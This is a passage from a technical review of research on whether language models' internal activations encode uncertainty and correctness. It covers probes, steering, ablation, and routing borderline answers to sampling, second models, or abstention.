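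The researcher can then run two tests. In the first, they apply an existing correctness or entropy probe to the matched questions. With 150 of each kind, a probe that cannot separate them would have an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. In the second, they train a new probe to predict the cause of the uncertainty and test it on other templates, such as questions about prizewinners or authors who share a name. If only the new probe succeeds, the activations contain the distinction, but the old probe did not learn it from its labels. If neither succeeds, users probably cannot rely on a linear probe at that layer and position to decide whether to look up a fact or ask what the question means.

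## Testing what the signal stands for inside the model

A probe that beats every outside reader and separates missing knowledge from ambiguity might still be detecting whether the model accepts its own answer, rather than whether the answer is right. Acceptance and correctness usually agree, so a probe trained on correctness labels can do well by detecting either. If a model accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones, a probe that detects only acceptance has an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness.

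The difference matters most for consistent mistakes such as Sydney, because a probe that reads endorsement will probably score them high.

### Right answers that the model rejects

Lu separated the two signals by studying cases in which they conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each gave eight answers to each mathematics problem and each question about film actors. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu counted a "yes" probability of at least 0.7 as endorsement and one of at most 0.3 as rejection, and dropped the question if either judgement fell in between. The remaining answers form four groups, according to whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the model endorsed or rejected it.

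| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The activations come from the last token of the answer, so they cannot depend on the later request for a judgement. Lu averaged them within each group and computed two directions from the averages:

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

self-judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

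The first compares right answers with wrong answers that received the same judgement. The second compares endorsed answers with rejected answers when both are right or both are wrong. Their sum is A − D, which is close to what an ordinary correctness probe learns, because most training examples belong to groups A and D.

Comparing B with C tests whether a score follows correctness or the model's judgement of its own answers. A score that follows correctness ranks the right but rejected answers (B) above the wrong but endorsed ones (C), and a score that follows self-judgement reverses that order.

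Lu first fitted a direction to right and wrong answers, without judgement labels. Each question supplied one answer of each kind, so the difference between the averages cancelled anything that depends on the question alone, including its difficulty. When Lu fitted this direction on one subject and tested it on the other, it ranked C above B for every model, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

The next table gives the results for the two separate directions, again fitted on one subject and tested on the conflict cases from the other. Each AUROC measures how well a direction predicts the label it is named after.

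| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases (0.57 to 0.93), and the correctness direction scored below chance in all eight (0.17 to 0.44). Lu found the same pattern on multiple-choice exam questions and questions about popular misconceptions.

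An AUROC of 0.17 means that the "correctness" direction ranked the endorsed wrong answer higher than the endorsed right one in 83% of pairs. Sorting answers into endorsed and rejected may explain part of this reversal. If a model endorses right answers with a probability of 0.99 and wrong ones with 0.80, both count as endorsed, and the difference A − C still contains some self-judgement.

Comparing B with C also shows only which signal is larger. Suppose a score adds 1 point for a right answer and 2 for an endorsed one. Every answer in B gets 1 point and every answer in C gets 2, so the AUROC for correctness is 0 even though the score partly depends on correctness. Lu therefore also analysed all four groups together. In every transfer, both directions' scores were more strongly related to self-judgement than to correctness, but a smaller correctness signal could still be present. That signal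 may also be specific to a subject, since Llama's correctness direction did work on new mathematics problems when Lu had fitted it on mathematics.

The test excludes hesitant judgements, so it provides no direct evidence about answers the model has only partial confidence in. The questions themselves may well be borderline, though, since the model answered each one both correctly and incorrectly. Because Lu selected the conflict cases, they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Larger models may also behave differently.

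A probe that reads only the question cannot track how the model judges a particular answer, so the result applies to it only indirectly. Such a probe could still learn whether the model tends to endorse its answers to that kind of question.

### Errors that look like correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* why a model's activations might be similar for right and wrong answers. A model's training text often mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together. That association gives a correct completion for "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and a wrong one for "Barack Obama was born in the city of". If the model uses the same association both times, its activations may look much the same.

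The researchers collected 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and recorded how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the probabilities changed more than they did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

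They then trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing the errors from correct answers.

| Predictor | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token activations | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

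Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. The last row shows that Wikipedia page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama, so much of the probe's success on these errors could come from detecting that a name is obscure.

They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject at least as heavily as correct answers do. This builds in some of the similarity, as they acknowledge for their attention measurements. Corrupting the activations of the subject and of the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, which is more independent evidence of the similarity.

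An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but above chance, so the activations for associated errors resemble those for correct recall but still contain some information that separates the two. Tan and colleagues' correctness probes did somewhat better on self-consistent errors.

These errors make up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall but about 29% of its mistakes on the most-viewed subjects. A probe tested mostly on obscure names will therefore look better than it would on the subjects people usually ask about.

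Further training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions on which it had made associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

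### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for signals of uncertainty and correctness in units smaller than a whole activation vector. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from tens of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable topic or property.

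They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice exam questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options. They kept the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy and the quarter with the highest, and sorted features by two comparisons:

- A feature that is more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers is an uncertainty feature.
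- A feature that is more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers is an incorrectness feature.
- A feature that passes both tests is "confounded", meaning that it goes with both uncertainty and error.

In Llama, this gave 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 confounded ones. To find out what they do, the researchers used ablation, which means removing part of a computation. They set features to zero and let the model finish its answer.

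Ablating a single uncertainty feature cut Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while ablating incorrectness features changed it by only −0.03 points on average. The researchers used a separate set of questions to pick 55 confounded features that each lowered entropy without hurting accuracy when ablated. Ablating all 55 together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 nats. Ablating random features changed hardly anything.

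An entropy of 0.205 corresponds to about 95% probability on one option and 5% on another. After the ablation, Llama therefore put almost all the probability on one option for most questions, yet 37% of its answers were still wrong. This is good evidence that output confidence can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

The evidence for a distinct set of incorrectness features is weaker. When Patel and colleagues included the middle half of the questions by splitting at the median entropy, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most were relabeled as confounded. The separation therefore depends on leaving out the borderline questions. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some incorrectness features may be chance findings, which would explain why ablating them does nothing.

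### Pushing along the probe's direction

Ablation removes something from the activations, whereas steering adds something. The researcher chooses a direction v and a strength α and replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv.

Adding αv to the activations changes the input to a linear probe's sigmoid by α(w·v), where w is the probe's weights. If v points the same way as w, the probe's score at that layer rises regardless of what the model does with the signal. The informative measurements are the readings in later layers and the text the model writes.

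In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 500 trivia questions to find the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added this direction just before the model began its answer, at six strengths of up to three standard deviations either way. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned any wrong answer into a right one.

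They suggest that the direction may correlate with errors without causing them, or that a push at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. A third possible explanation is that the model lacked the facts. If a probe correctly detects that a model never learned who founded a company, raising the probe's reading will not supply the founder's name. A better test of a confidence signal is whether changing it makes the model more or less willing to answer.

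The paper's numbers also warrant some caution because its abstract and results table disagree. For Pythia 6.9B, output confidence beat the probe by 0.157 AUROC according to the abstract, but by 0.101 according to the table.

### The best probe need not be the best push

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studies a further reason why steering can fail. To see how it arises, suppose an activation has two entries and only the first differs between right and wrong answers, by one unit on average. Both entries also contain normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and the noise in one has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the other.

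Reading the first entry alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cancels most of the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.95. But a push along this better probe moves the first entry only 74% as far as an equally long push along that entry alone. The rest of the push changes the second entry, which is unrelated to correctness.

The researchers compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

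w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1.

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives a direction close to Δμ, while a small λ corrects more for the variation within each class. They measured how well each direction worked as a probe and as a push, and chose the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

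In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was closer to the noise-corrected end than the best steering direction was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ. Reusing a probe as a steering direction can thus make a signal look less influential than it is. This doesn't explain Roy and colleagues' result, because they steered along a difference between averages, which is the kind of direction that steers well.

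Sadeghi and Becker also pushed models towards "unknown" on questions about little-known facts. Their direction was the average difference between questions for which none of six answers was correct and questions for which at least one was. They called an error uncertain if at most two of five sampled answers repeated it, and confident if at least four did. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of questions the model declined to answer.

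| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

Pushing the activations along this direction made the models decline many answers they were unsure of, but it hardly affected the mistakes they repeated. This is consistent with the direction reflecting confidence more than truth. It may also reflect the decision to decline, because the models had already declined 68% to 92% of the questions in the "unknown" group, depending on the model.

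The push rarely produced correct answers. Among errors for which at least one of the five samples had been right, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Almost any push can change an answer that is nearly tied with another. The exact zero in the seven-model study is therefore surprising, and its push may have either barely changed the answers or damaged them.

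Stronger pushes in random directions also made the models decline to answer far more often on uncertain errors than on confident ones. Borderline inputs therefore respond to almost any disturbance, so a steering result on them means little unless it is compared with a random direction.

### A difficulty reading that the model seems to ignore

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tested a signal closer to input difficulty. They trained linear probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict the logarithm of the number of tokens Qwen3.5 4B writes while reasoning. They preregistered the steering test.

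On 60 problems, the researchers shifted the model's layer 15 activations by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. The readings in later layers moved by about 0.19 either way. If they are natural logarithms of token counts, that is roughly a fifth more or fewer predicted tokens. The actual length of the reasoning did not change.

The push evidently reached the later layers, so this failure is more informative than it would be if the push had changed nothing. But the test covered only one model, one layer, one direction and one strength, and the same probe's information was spread over about 20 to 50 dimensions. A change of a fifth in reasoning length may also be hard to detect with 60 problems, since the length varies from run to run. Sheng and colleagues had earlier found a different direction that did change reasoning length, so the length can be steered.

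### Confidence and answers depend on the same layers

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) ablated parts of the model rather than the probe's direction. They sampled 32 answers per question and trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict the success rate. Then they zeroed the output of one component at a time, either a layer's attention or its feed-forward part. After each ablation, they compared the change in accuracy with the change in the probe's average score.

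The components that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe. The match was better than for randomly shuffled components in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but in the median case, the change in the probe's score explained only a third of the variation in accuracy.

Causal tracing, a finer method, gave a closer match. The researchers blanked out the name in a question, for example "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" in a question about his religion, which usually lowered both the probability of the right answer and the probe's score. They then restored the original activation at a single layer and position and measured how much the probability and the score recovered. For most models, the recovery in the probe's score explained over 60% of the variation in the recovery of the right answer's probability.

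Teplica and colleagues infer that the probe's confidence comes mainly from the process of answering rather than from a separate calculation. This is evidence against the probe reading only surface features such as length or topic words. It is less helpful for separating recall of the fact from familiarity with the name, because both pass through the activations of the name. It also does not show that the model uses the signal. The probe reads activations after the last layer, so any damage to the recall of a fact is likely to reach it either way.

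The result can be consistent with the separate features that Patel and colleagues found, because one study examined layers and the other examined features. One layer can contain thousands of features, so confidence and correctness can depend on the same layers but on partly different features within them.

### A confidence signal that the model does use

The best evidence that a model uses an internal confidence signal comes from its activations just after the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, then asked it to state its confidence. They focused on the line break right after the answer, where the activation cannot depend on the request because the request comes later.

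Four kinds of intervention at the line break changed the stated confidence:

- Steering towards high or low confidence raised or lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25.
- Replacing the words of the answer with an average pushed the stated confidence down to the lowest category, and restoring the original activation at the line break brought part of it back. This kind of restoration is called activation patching.
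- Ablating the activation at the line break partly disrupted the confidence reports.
- Swapping in the activation from a question with a different confidence level moved the report towards that level. Swaps between equally confident questions had smaller effects.

The swap is the most informative of these interventions, because the transplanted activation comes from an ordinary run of the model and the question and answer stay the same. At the next token, steering, patching, ablation and swapping had no such effects, although linear probes could decode confidence there too. A signal can therefore be easy to decode at a position where the model does not use it.

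The researchers also tested the last token before the answer, where many question-only probes read the activations. Steering, patching and ablation there did not affect the model's stated confidence. A linear probe at this position explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. In Gemma, then, a question-only probe and the model's stated confidence seem to rely on largely different signals. The position may still influence how the model answers, since the model generates the first word of the answer from it.

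*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same signal helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each of its answers right or wrong, and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

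Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break had an AUROC of 0.958 for predicting which ones Gemma would reject. The best combination of output measures, including stated confidence, reached 0.715. Predicting whether a second attempt would succeed was much harder. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.614 and the output measures 0.475. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.774 and 0.568. The signal therefore contains some information about whether the model can find the right answer, but not much in Gemma.

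To test whether Gemma uses the signal, the researchers measured how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. They used d′, a statistic that is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Answer replaced with an average | 0.09 |
| Same, with the line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the answer ablated at layer 27 | 0.82 |
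| That token and the line break ablated at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring one position recovered about three quarters of the lost sensitivity, but ablating the line break alone changed d′ by at most 0.06 at any layer. Ablating the line break had a visible effect only when the researchers also ablated the last token of the answer, which suggests that both positions hold a copy of the signal.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) extends this to whether models decline to answer a question. Models declined less often when steered towards higher confidence and more often when steered towards lower confidence.

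These experiments show that models act on an assessment of their own answers. In Lu's test, this assessment is the self-judgement, which accepted about two thirds of Gemma's wrong answers. A signal can therefore help determine a model's stated confidence and still miss most of the model's mistakes.

### What a failed intervention rules out

If steering fails, changing the activations along that direction, at that position and strength, was not enough to change the measured outcome. This result matters to anyone hoping to control a model with the same intervention. It doesn't show that the model ignores the information, or that the activations lack it, since the probe has already read it from them.

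In the line-break experiment, a researcher who ablated only that position would have found no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the model does not use the signal there. Copies of a signal elsewhere in the model can hide its role, and so can testing with a direction that predicts uncertainty well but steers the model poorly. The result also depends on which outcome the researcher measures, since steering towards confidence may change whether a model declines a question even if it never corrects a wrong answer.

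A failure would be more convincing if the push changed the readings in later layers, covered several positions at once, and still did not change how readily the model answered. None of the studies above reports such a test for a probe that reads only the question.

An intervention that changes the model's behavior can still be hard to interpret, because a strong push can move activations to values that never occur in normal use. The model's reaction is then weak evidence of how it usually works. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this and found that their interventions stayed within the range of differences that occur naturally between questions.

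A score that predicts errors is enough for deciding which answers to check, even if the model doesn't use the signal behind it. Claiming that a model is aware of its own ignorance also requires causal evidence that the model uses the signal, and so far that evidence comes mostly from activations after the answer.

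## Getting more evidence on borderline inputs

When a calibrated probe outputs 0.5, a system can look for more evidence or withhold the answer. The options differ in the resources they require and in which causes of the score they can resolve.

| Response | Extra cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Read more of the same computation | Almost none | Sure successes and sure failures that look alike at one layer |
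| Sample more answers | One generation per answer | Whether the model's answers vary |
| Ask another system | A call to a larger model or a person | Facts the model lacks, and errors it repeats |
| Abstain | A lost answer, which may have been right | Nothing, but it limits the damage |

None of these resolves an ambiguous question. For that, the system has to ask the user what they meant.

### Reading the path as well as the endpoint

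The extra evidence that takes the least compute comes from activations the model computes anyway. One way to get it is to probe them again after the model answers. *HARISSA* (2026) uses probes before and after the answer to choose which size of model should handle each question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system reached 85.7% accuracy at 33.0 seconds per question with both probes, and 85.2% at 55.1 seconds with only the probe before the answer.

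Eusebi and colleagues stay at the last token of the prompt and read how the activations build up from layer to layer. At each layer, the feed-forward part of the network adds an update m_l to the residual stream. The researchers track these updates and their running total, s_l = m_1 + … + m_l, and leave out the updates from attention. They describe the path with eleven features per layer, including:

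- the size of the update compared with the average layer's
- curvature, 1 − cos(m_(l−1), m_l), which is high when the path turns sharply
- the alignment of the update with the running total so far, which is negative when a layer undoes earlier work
- the alignment of the running total with its final value
- coherence, the length of the running total divided by the summed lengths of all updates so far

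Suppose one path consists of the updates (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another consists of (3, 0) and (−1, 0). Both end at (2, 0), but the first path has a curvature of 0 and a coherence of 1, while the second has a curvature of 2 and a coherence of 2/4, or 0.5.

Their probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It takes each feature twice, once as it is and once multiplied by the model's output confidence, so it can give a sharp turn more weight when the model is confident. They trained a separate probe for each combination of nine models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions. The datasets covered exam questions, reading comprehension, everyday inference, dialogue and summaries.

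They judged each probe by how well it would help a system decide when to abstain. If a system answers only the 40% of questions it is most confident about, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages this risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

The path probe had a lower AURC than output confidence in 41 of the 45 combinations. It helped most where output confidence performed worst. For Llama 3.2 3B on exam questions, AURC fell from 50.5% to 28.7%, while for Qwen2.5 14B on the same questions it fell only from 11.1% to 10.9%.

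Eusebi and colleagues also sorted the questions into bands of output confidence and computed the AUROC within each band. Output confidence scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 outside the highest band, and the path probe did better in nearly all the bands. Output confidence scored low partly because it hardly varies within a narrow band, but the path evidently contains information about errors that output confidence lacks.

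These bands do not group questions by the static probe's score, however. The static probe already reads the activations, so the path may add no information about a question the probe scores at 0.5. Testing this would require sorting questions by the probe's score and checking whether the path separates right from wrong answers among those scored near 0.5.

The results also give reason to doubt that the path features contain anything a larger probe would miss. Eusebi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the raw activations from all layers, and its AURC was lower than the path probe's in 35 of the 45 combinations, higher in nine and tied in one. The paper says that the path probe matched or beat the network in 24 combinations, which is true only if gaps of less than one percentage point count as matches. On summaries, the network's AURC was lower for every model, by 2.8 to 14.5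 points. The comparison did not include a single-layer probe, so it does not show how much the path adds to one layer's activations.

The main advantage of the path features is that people can interpret them, but what they reveal depends on the task. For Qwen2.5 14B, errors on summaries were associated with unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network, while errors in reading comprehension had no similar signal concentrated in one part of the network. On datasets left out of training, the path probe beat output confidence in only some cases.

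*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* also uses the steps between layers. It fits Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's update from the layer before, one set for questions the model got right and one for those it got wrong. It checks which set better explains the updates on a new question. On the MMLU exam questions, the best version for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.770 to 0.829. These scores were less than 0.001 above those of a probe on the answer token's raw activations, which is less than the variation between test folds.

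For borderline questions, it therefore makes sense to try a probe on several layers first. It may separate some sure successes from sure failures, as in group B, but it cannot predict a model's answer when the answer varies from one sample to the next, as in group A.

### What repeated answers show without an answer key

Ten new answers per question are enough to distinguish group A from group B if you have an answer key. A deployed system has no key, so it can only check whether the answers agree. When the question is Australia's capital, that check can't distinguish ten wrong answers of "Sydney" from ten correct answers of "Canberra".

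Agreement is useful only to the extent that unanimous answers to borderline questions tend to be right. The overall accuracy of unanimous answers is a poor guide, because it includes the easy questions that the probe scored near 1. The operator should measure the accuracy of unanimous answers during development, using only borderline questions with known answers.

When the samples disagree, the most common answer is often better than a single one, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If the model is right half the time and its wrong answers all differ, the right answer will almost always be the most common of ten. But if it gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, the most common answer is no more likely to be right than a single one.

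### Probes during reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a probe can read its activations at any point in that process. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early such a reading becomes useful on 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. Qwen3 8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

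A linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76% after four reasoning tokens. The best combination of entropy and length reached an AUROC of 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances within the first few tokens.

Difficulty explains much of this result. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. A predictor that used only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on the full set and an accuracy of about 77%, as good as the probe's. David did not test a probe on the question alone either, so the four reasoning tokens may have added nothing.

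By 32 tokens, the AUROC had risen to 0.84 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. This could mean that the reasoning helps, but each half had only about 150 test problems, and the model failed on only about 22 of the easy ones. The model also had a limit of 512 tokens, which it reached on 566 problems, so some failures may be unfinished answers. In that case, the probe was partly predicting length.

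Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked which wrong answers such a probe misses. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. Unlike a static probe, theirs is a small transformer that reads activations from every reasoning step up to the current one. Its scores were well calibrated, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used text features.

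The researchers then restarted each wrong attempt from many points, usually eight times per point, and graded the results. They treated an attempt as recoverable from a given point if more than a tenth of the continuations from that point, or from a later one, reached the right answer. They used this to sort the failures into three kinds. The table shows the share of each kind that the probe missed by giving the wrong attempt a final score of at least 0.5.

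| Kind of wrong attempt | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Recoverable until one particular step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe was best at catching failures that another attempt could easily fix. It missed most failures on problems the model could not solve. Even a calibrated probe can miss these, because wrong attempts were a minority of the data. A system that sampled again whenever the score fell below 0.5 would therefore not reconsider most of them.

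This ordering varies between probes, so it is not a fixed property of the activations. The 8B probe scored an attempt that one step had ruined above a recoverable one in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained on how often the continuations succeeded, did so in only 40%. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the change of labels may not fully explain the difference.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step that ruined an attempt, which would show where a system should restart. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. The probes may have been at a disadvantage, because for about half of the attempts the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier one.

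### Asking another system

A second model is most useful when the first repeats the same error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. They therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores.

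On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were tested on a different one. The second model processes the answer without generating any text, so the method adds only one forward pass.

Most of the benefit of adding a second model seems to come from its greater knowledge. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on that model had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the first probe. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination gave the first model's probe zero weight.

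Running a large second model on every question takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to reserve it for the uncertain ones. The most developed work on such cascades comes from safety monitoring. The probes in the next three studies classify the content of a text, for example as harmful or harmless. They do not estimate the model's confidence or the chance that its answer is right, so only the idea of routing uncertain inputs to a second model applies here.

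McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that detect conversations in which a model's response could cause serious harm. Their cascade sends a fixed share of conversations to a language model as a second classifier, then averages the probe's score with the model's. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second classifier, sending it 40% of the conversations worked as well as having it classify all of them without the probe.

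McKenzie and colleagues selected the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, rather than to 0.5, because their probe was not well calibrated. This suited their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. If only 2% of conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be plainly harmless, and the rule would select the wrong ones. The same would happen with a correctness probe on a model that is right 95% of the time.

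Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, keep the second stage inside the probe. Their classifier for harmful prompts starts as a linear probe and can add further terms:

s = b + w·h + Σ λ_r (u_r·h)² + …, up to the fifth power.

Here h is the average activation over the prompt, and the vectors u_r and weights λ_r are fitted one power at a time, with the earlier terms held fixed. After each power, the classifier stops if sigmoid(s) lies outside a middle band. Otherwise it computes the next power. Stopping early performed about as well as using every term on every prompt, with little more computation than the linear probe. But the full version improved on the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100 on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The added terms can help when a curved boundary separates the inputs and a straight one does not,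 but not when the inputs have similar activations.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object to routing by uncertainty at all, because an uncertain case is worth sending only if the expert would do better. They define the value of sending an input as

v = (expert's probability for the true label) − (probe's probability for the true label),

and train a second probe to predict v from the activations. In one of their examples, the first probe correctly scored a radiology report at 0.051, meaning low-stakes. That score was close enough to the median for McKenzie and colleagues' rule to send the report to the expert, which wrongly called it high-stakes.

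When the system could send up to 35% of inputs to a strong expert, the new rule improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over McKenzie and colleagues' rule. With a weak expert, which was worse than the probe on average, the gain was 6.6 points, and the new rule stopped sending inputs at about 35% even when the budget allowed more. Its predictions of v were rough, with rank correlations of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. Both uncertainty rules in the comparison used distance from the median, so the study does not show how the new rule compares with sending the inputs that a well-calibrated probe scores near 0.5.

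For correctness, the corresponding value of sending a question to the larger model is that model's chance of being right minus the smaller model's. Suppose two questions both score 0.5, and the larger model has a 95% chance of answering one correctly and a 50% chance on the other. Sending the first gains 0.45 correct answers on average, and sending the other gains nothing. A question that scores 0.8 would be a better choice than the one with no gain if the larger model had a 95% chance on it, because sending it would gain 0.15.

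### When the training data contain too few failures

Some questions should score near 0.5 but don't, because the probe was trained on few examples of the model failing. Hager and colleagues addressed this problem by training probes on a damaged copy of the model, a method they call inducing artificial uncertainty. Their training set had 1,000 easy questions that all three of their models answered with over 90% accuracy. They compared damage from random noise (dropout) with damage from training the copy to do worse on a set of science questions (unlearning).

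The amount of damage matters, but there is no direct way to choose it without hard questions. The researchers picked the amount that made the probe's scores on easy questions vary most, assuming that a useful probe should produce a range of scores. This worked reasonably well on two sets of hard science questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 settings and unlearning in 10.

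Nearly all of the improvement was in calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, with activations read after the answer, dropout lowered the calibration error from 0.551 to 0.179, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.685 to 0.624. The AUROC rose in six of the 12 settings with dropout and in four with unlearning. The method can lower overconfident scores towards the middle, but it does not reliably show which of those answers are wrong.

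The corrected scores were still poor. Always predicting the model's actual accuracy on the hard questions would have given a better Brier score in 10 of the 12 settings. Dropout also made some probes too cautious on easy questions. For Phi-4, which answered 97.9% of them correctly, the calibration error before the answer rose from 0.065 to 0.267. If even a few hundred hard questions with reliable answers are available, recalibrating on them is probably better.

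### A worked budget

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a calibrated probe scores 200 of the answers between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.5. About 100 of those answers are right, so withholding all 200 would avoid about 100 wrong answers and lose about 100 right ones.

Sampling ten more answers to each of the 200 borderline inputs takes 2,000 generations, compared with 10,000 for the full set. The following mix is invented but consistent with the probe's scores.

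| Questions in the band | Number | What ten samples show | What could settle them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60 | One answer | A second model or a reference source |
| Always wrong in the same way | 60 | One answer | A second model or a reference source |
| Right half the time, scattered wrong answers | 30 | One leading answer | The samples themselves |
| Right half the time, one wrong answer | 30 | Two answers, about equally often | A second model or a reference source |
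| Ambiguous, with two correct readings | 20 | Two answers, about equally often | The user |

The samples help find the right answer only for the 30 questions with scattered wrong answers. Choosing the most common answer for those questions raises the number of right answers from about 15 to nearly 30, but each extra right answer requires more than 130 generations.

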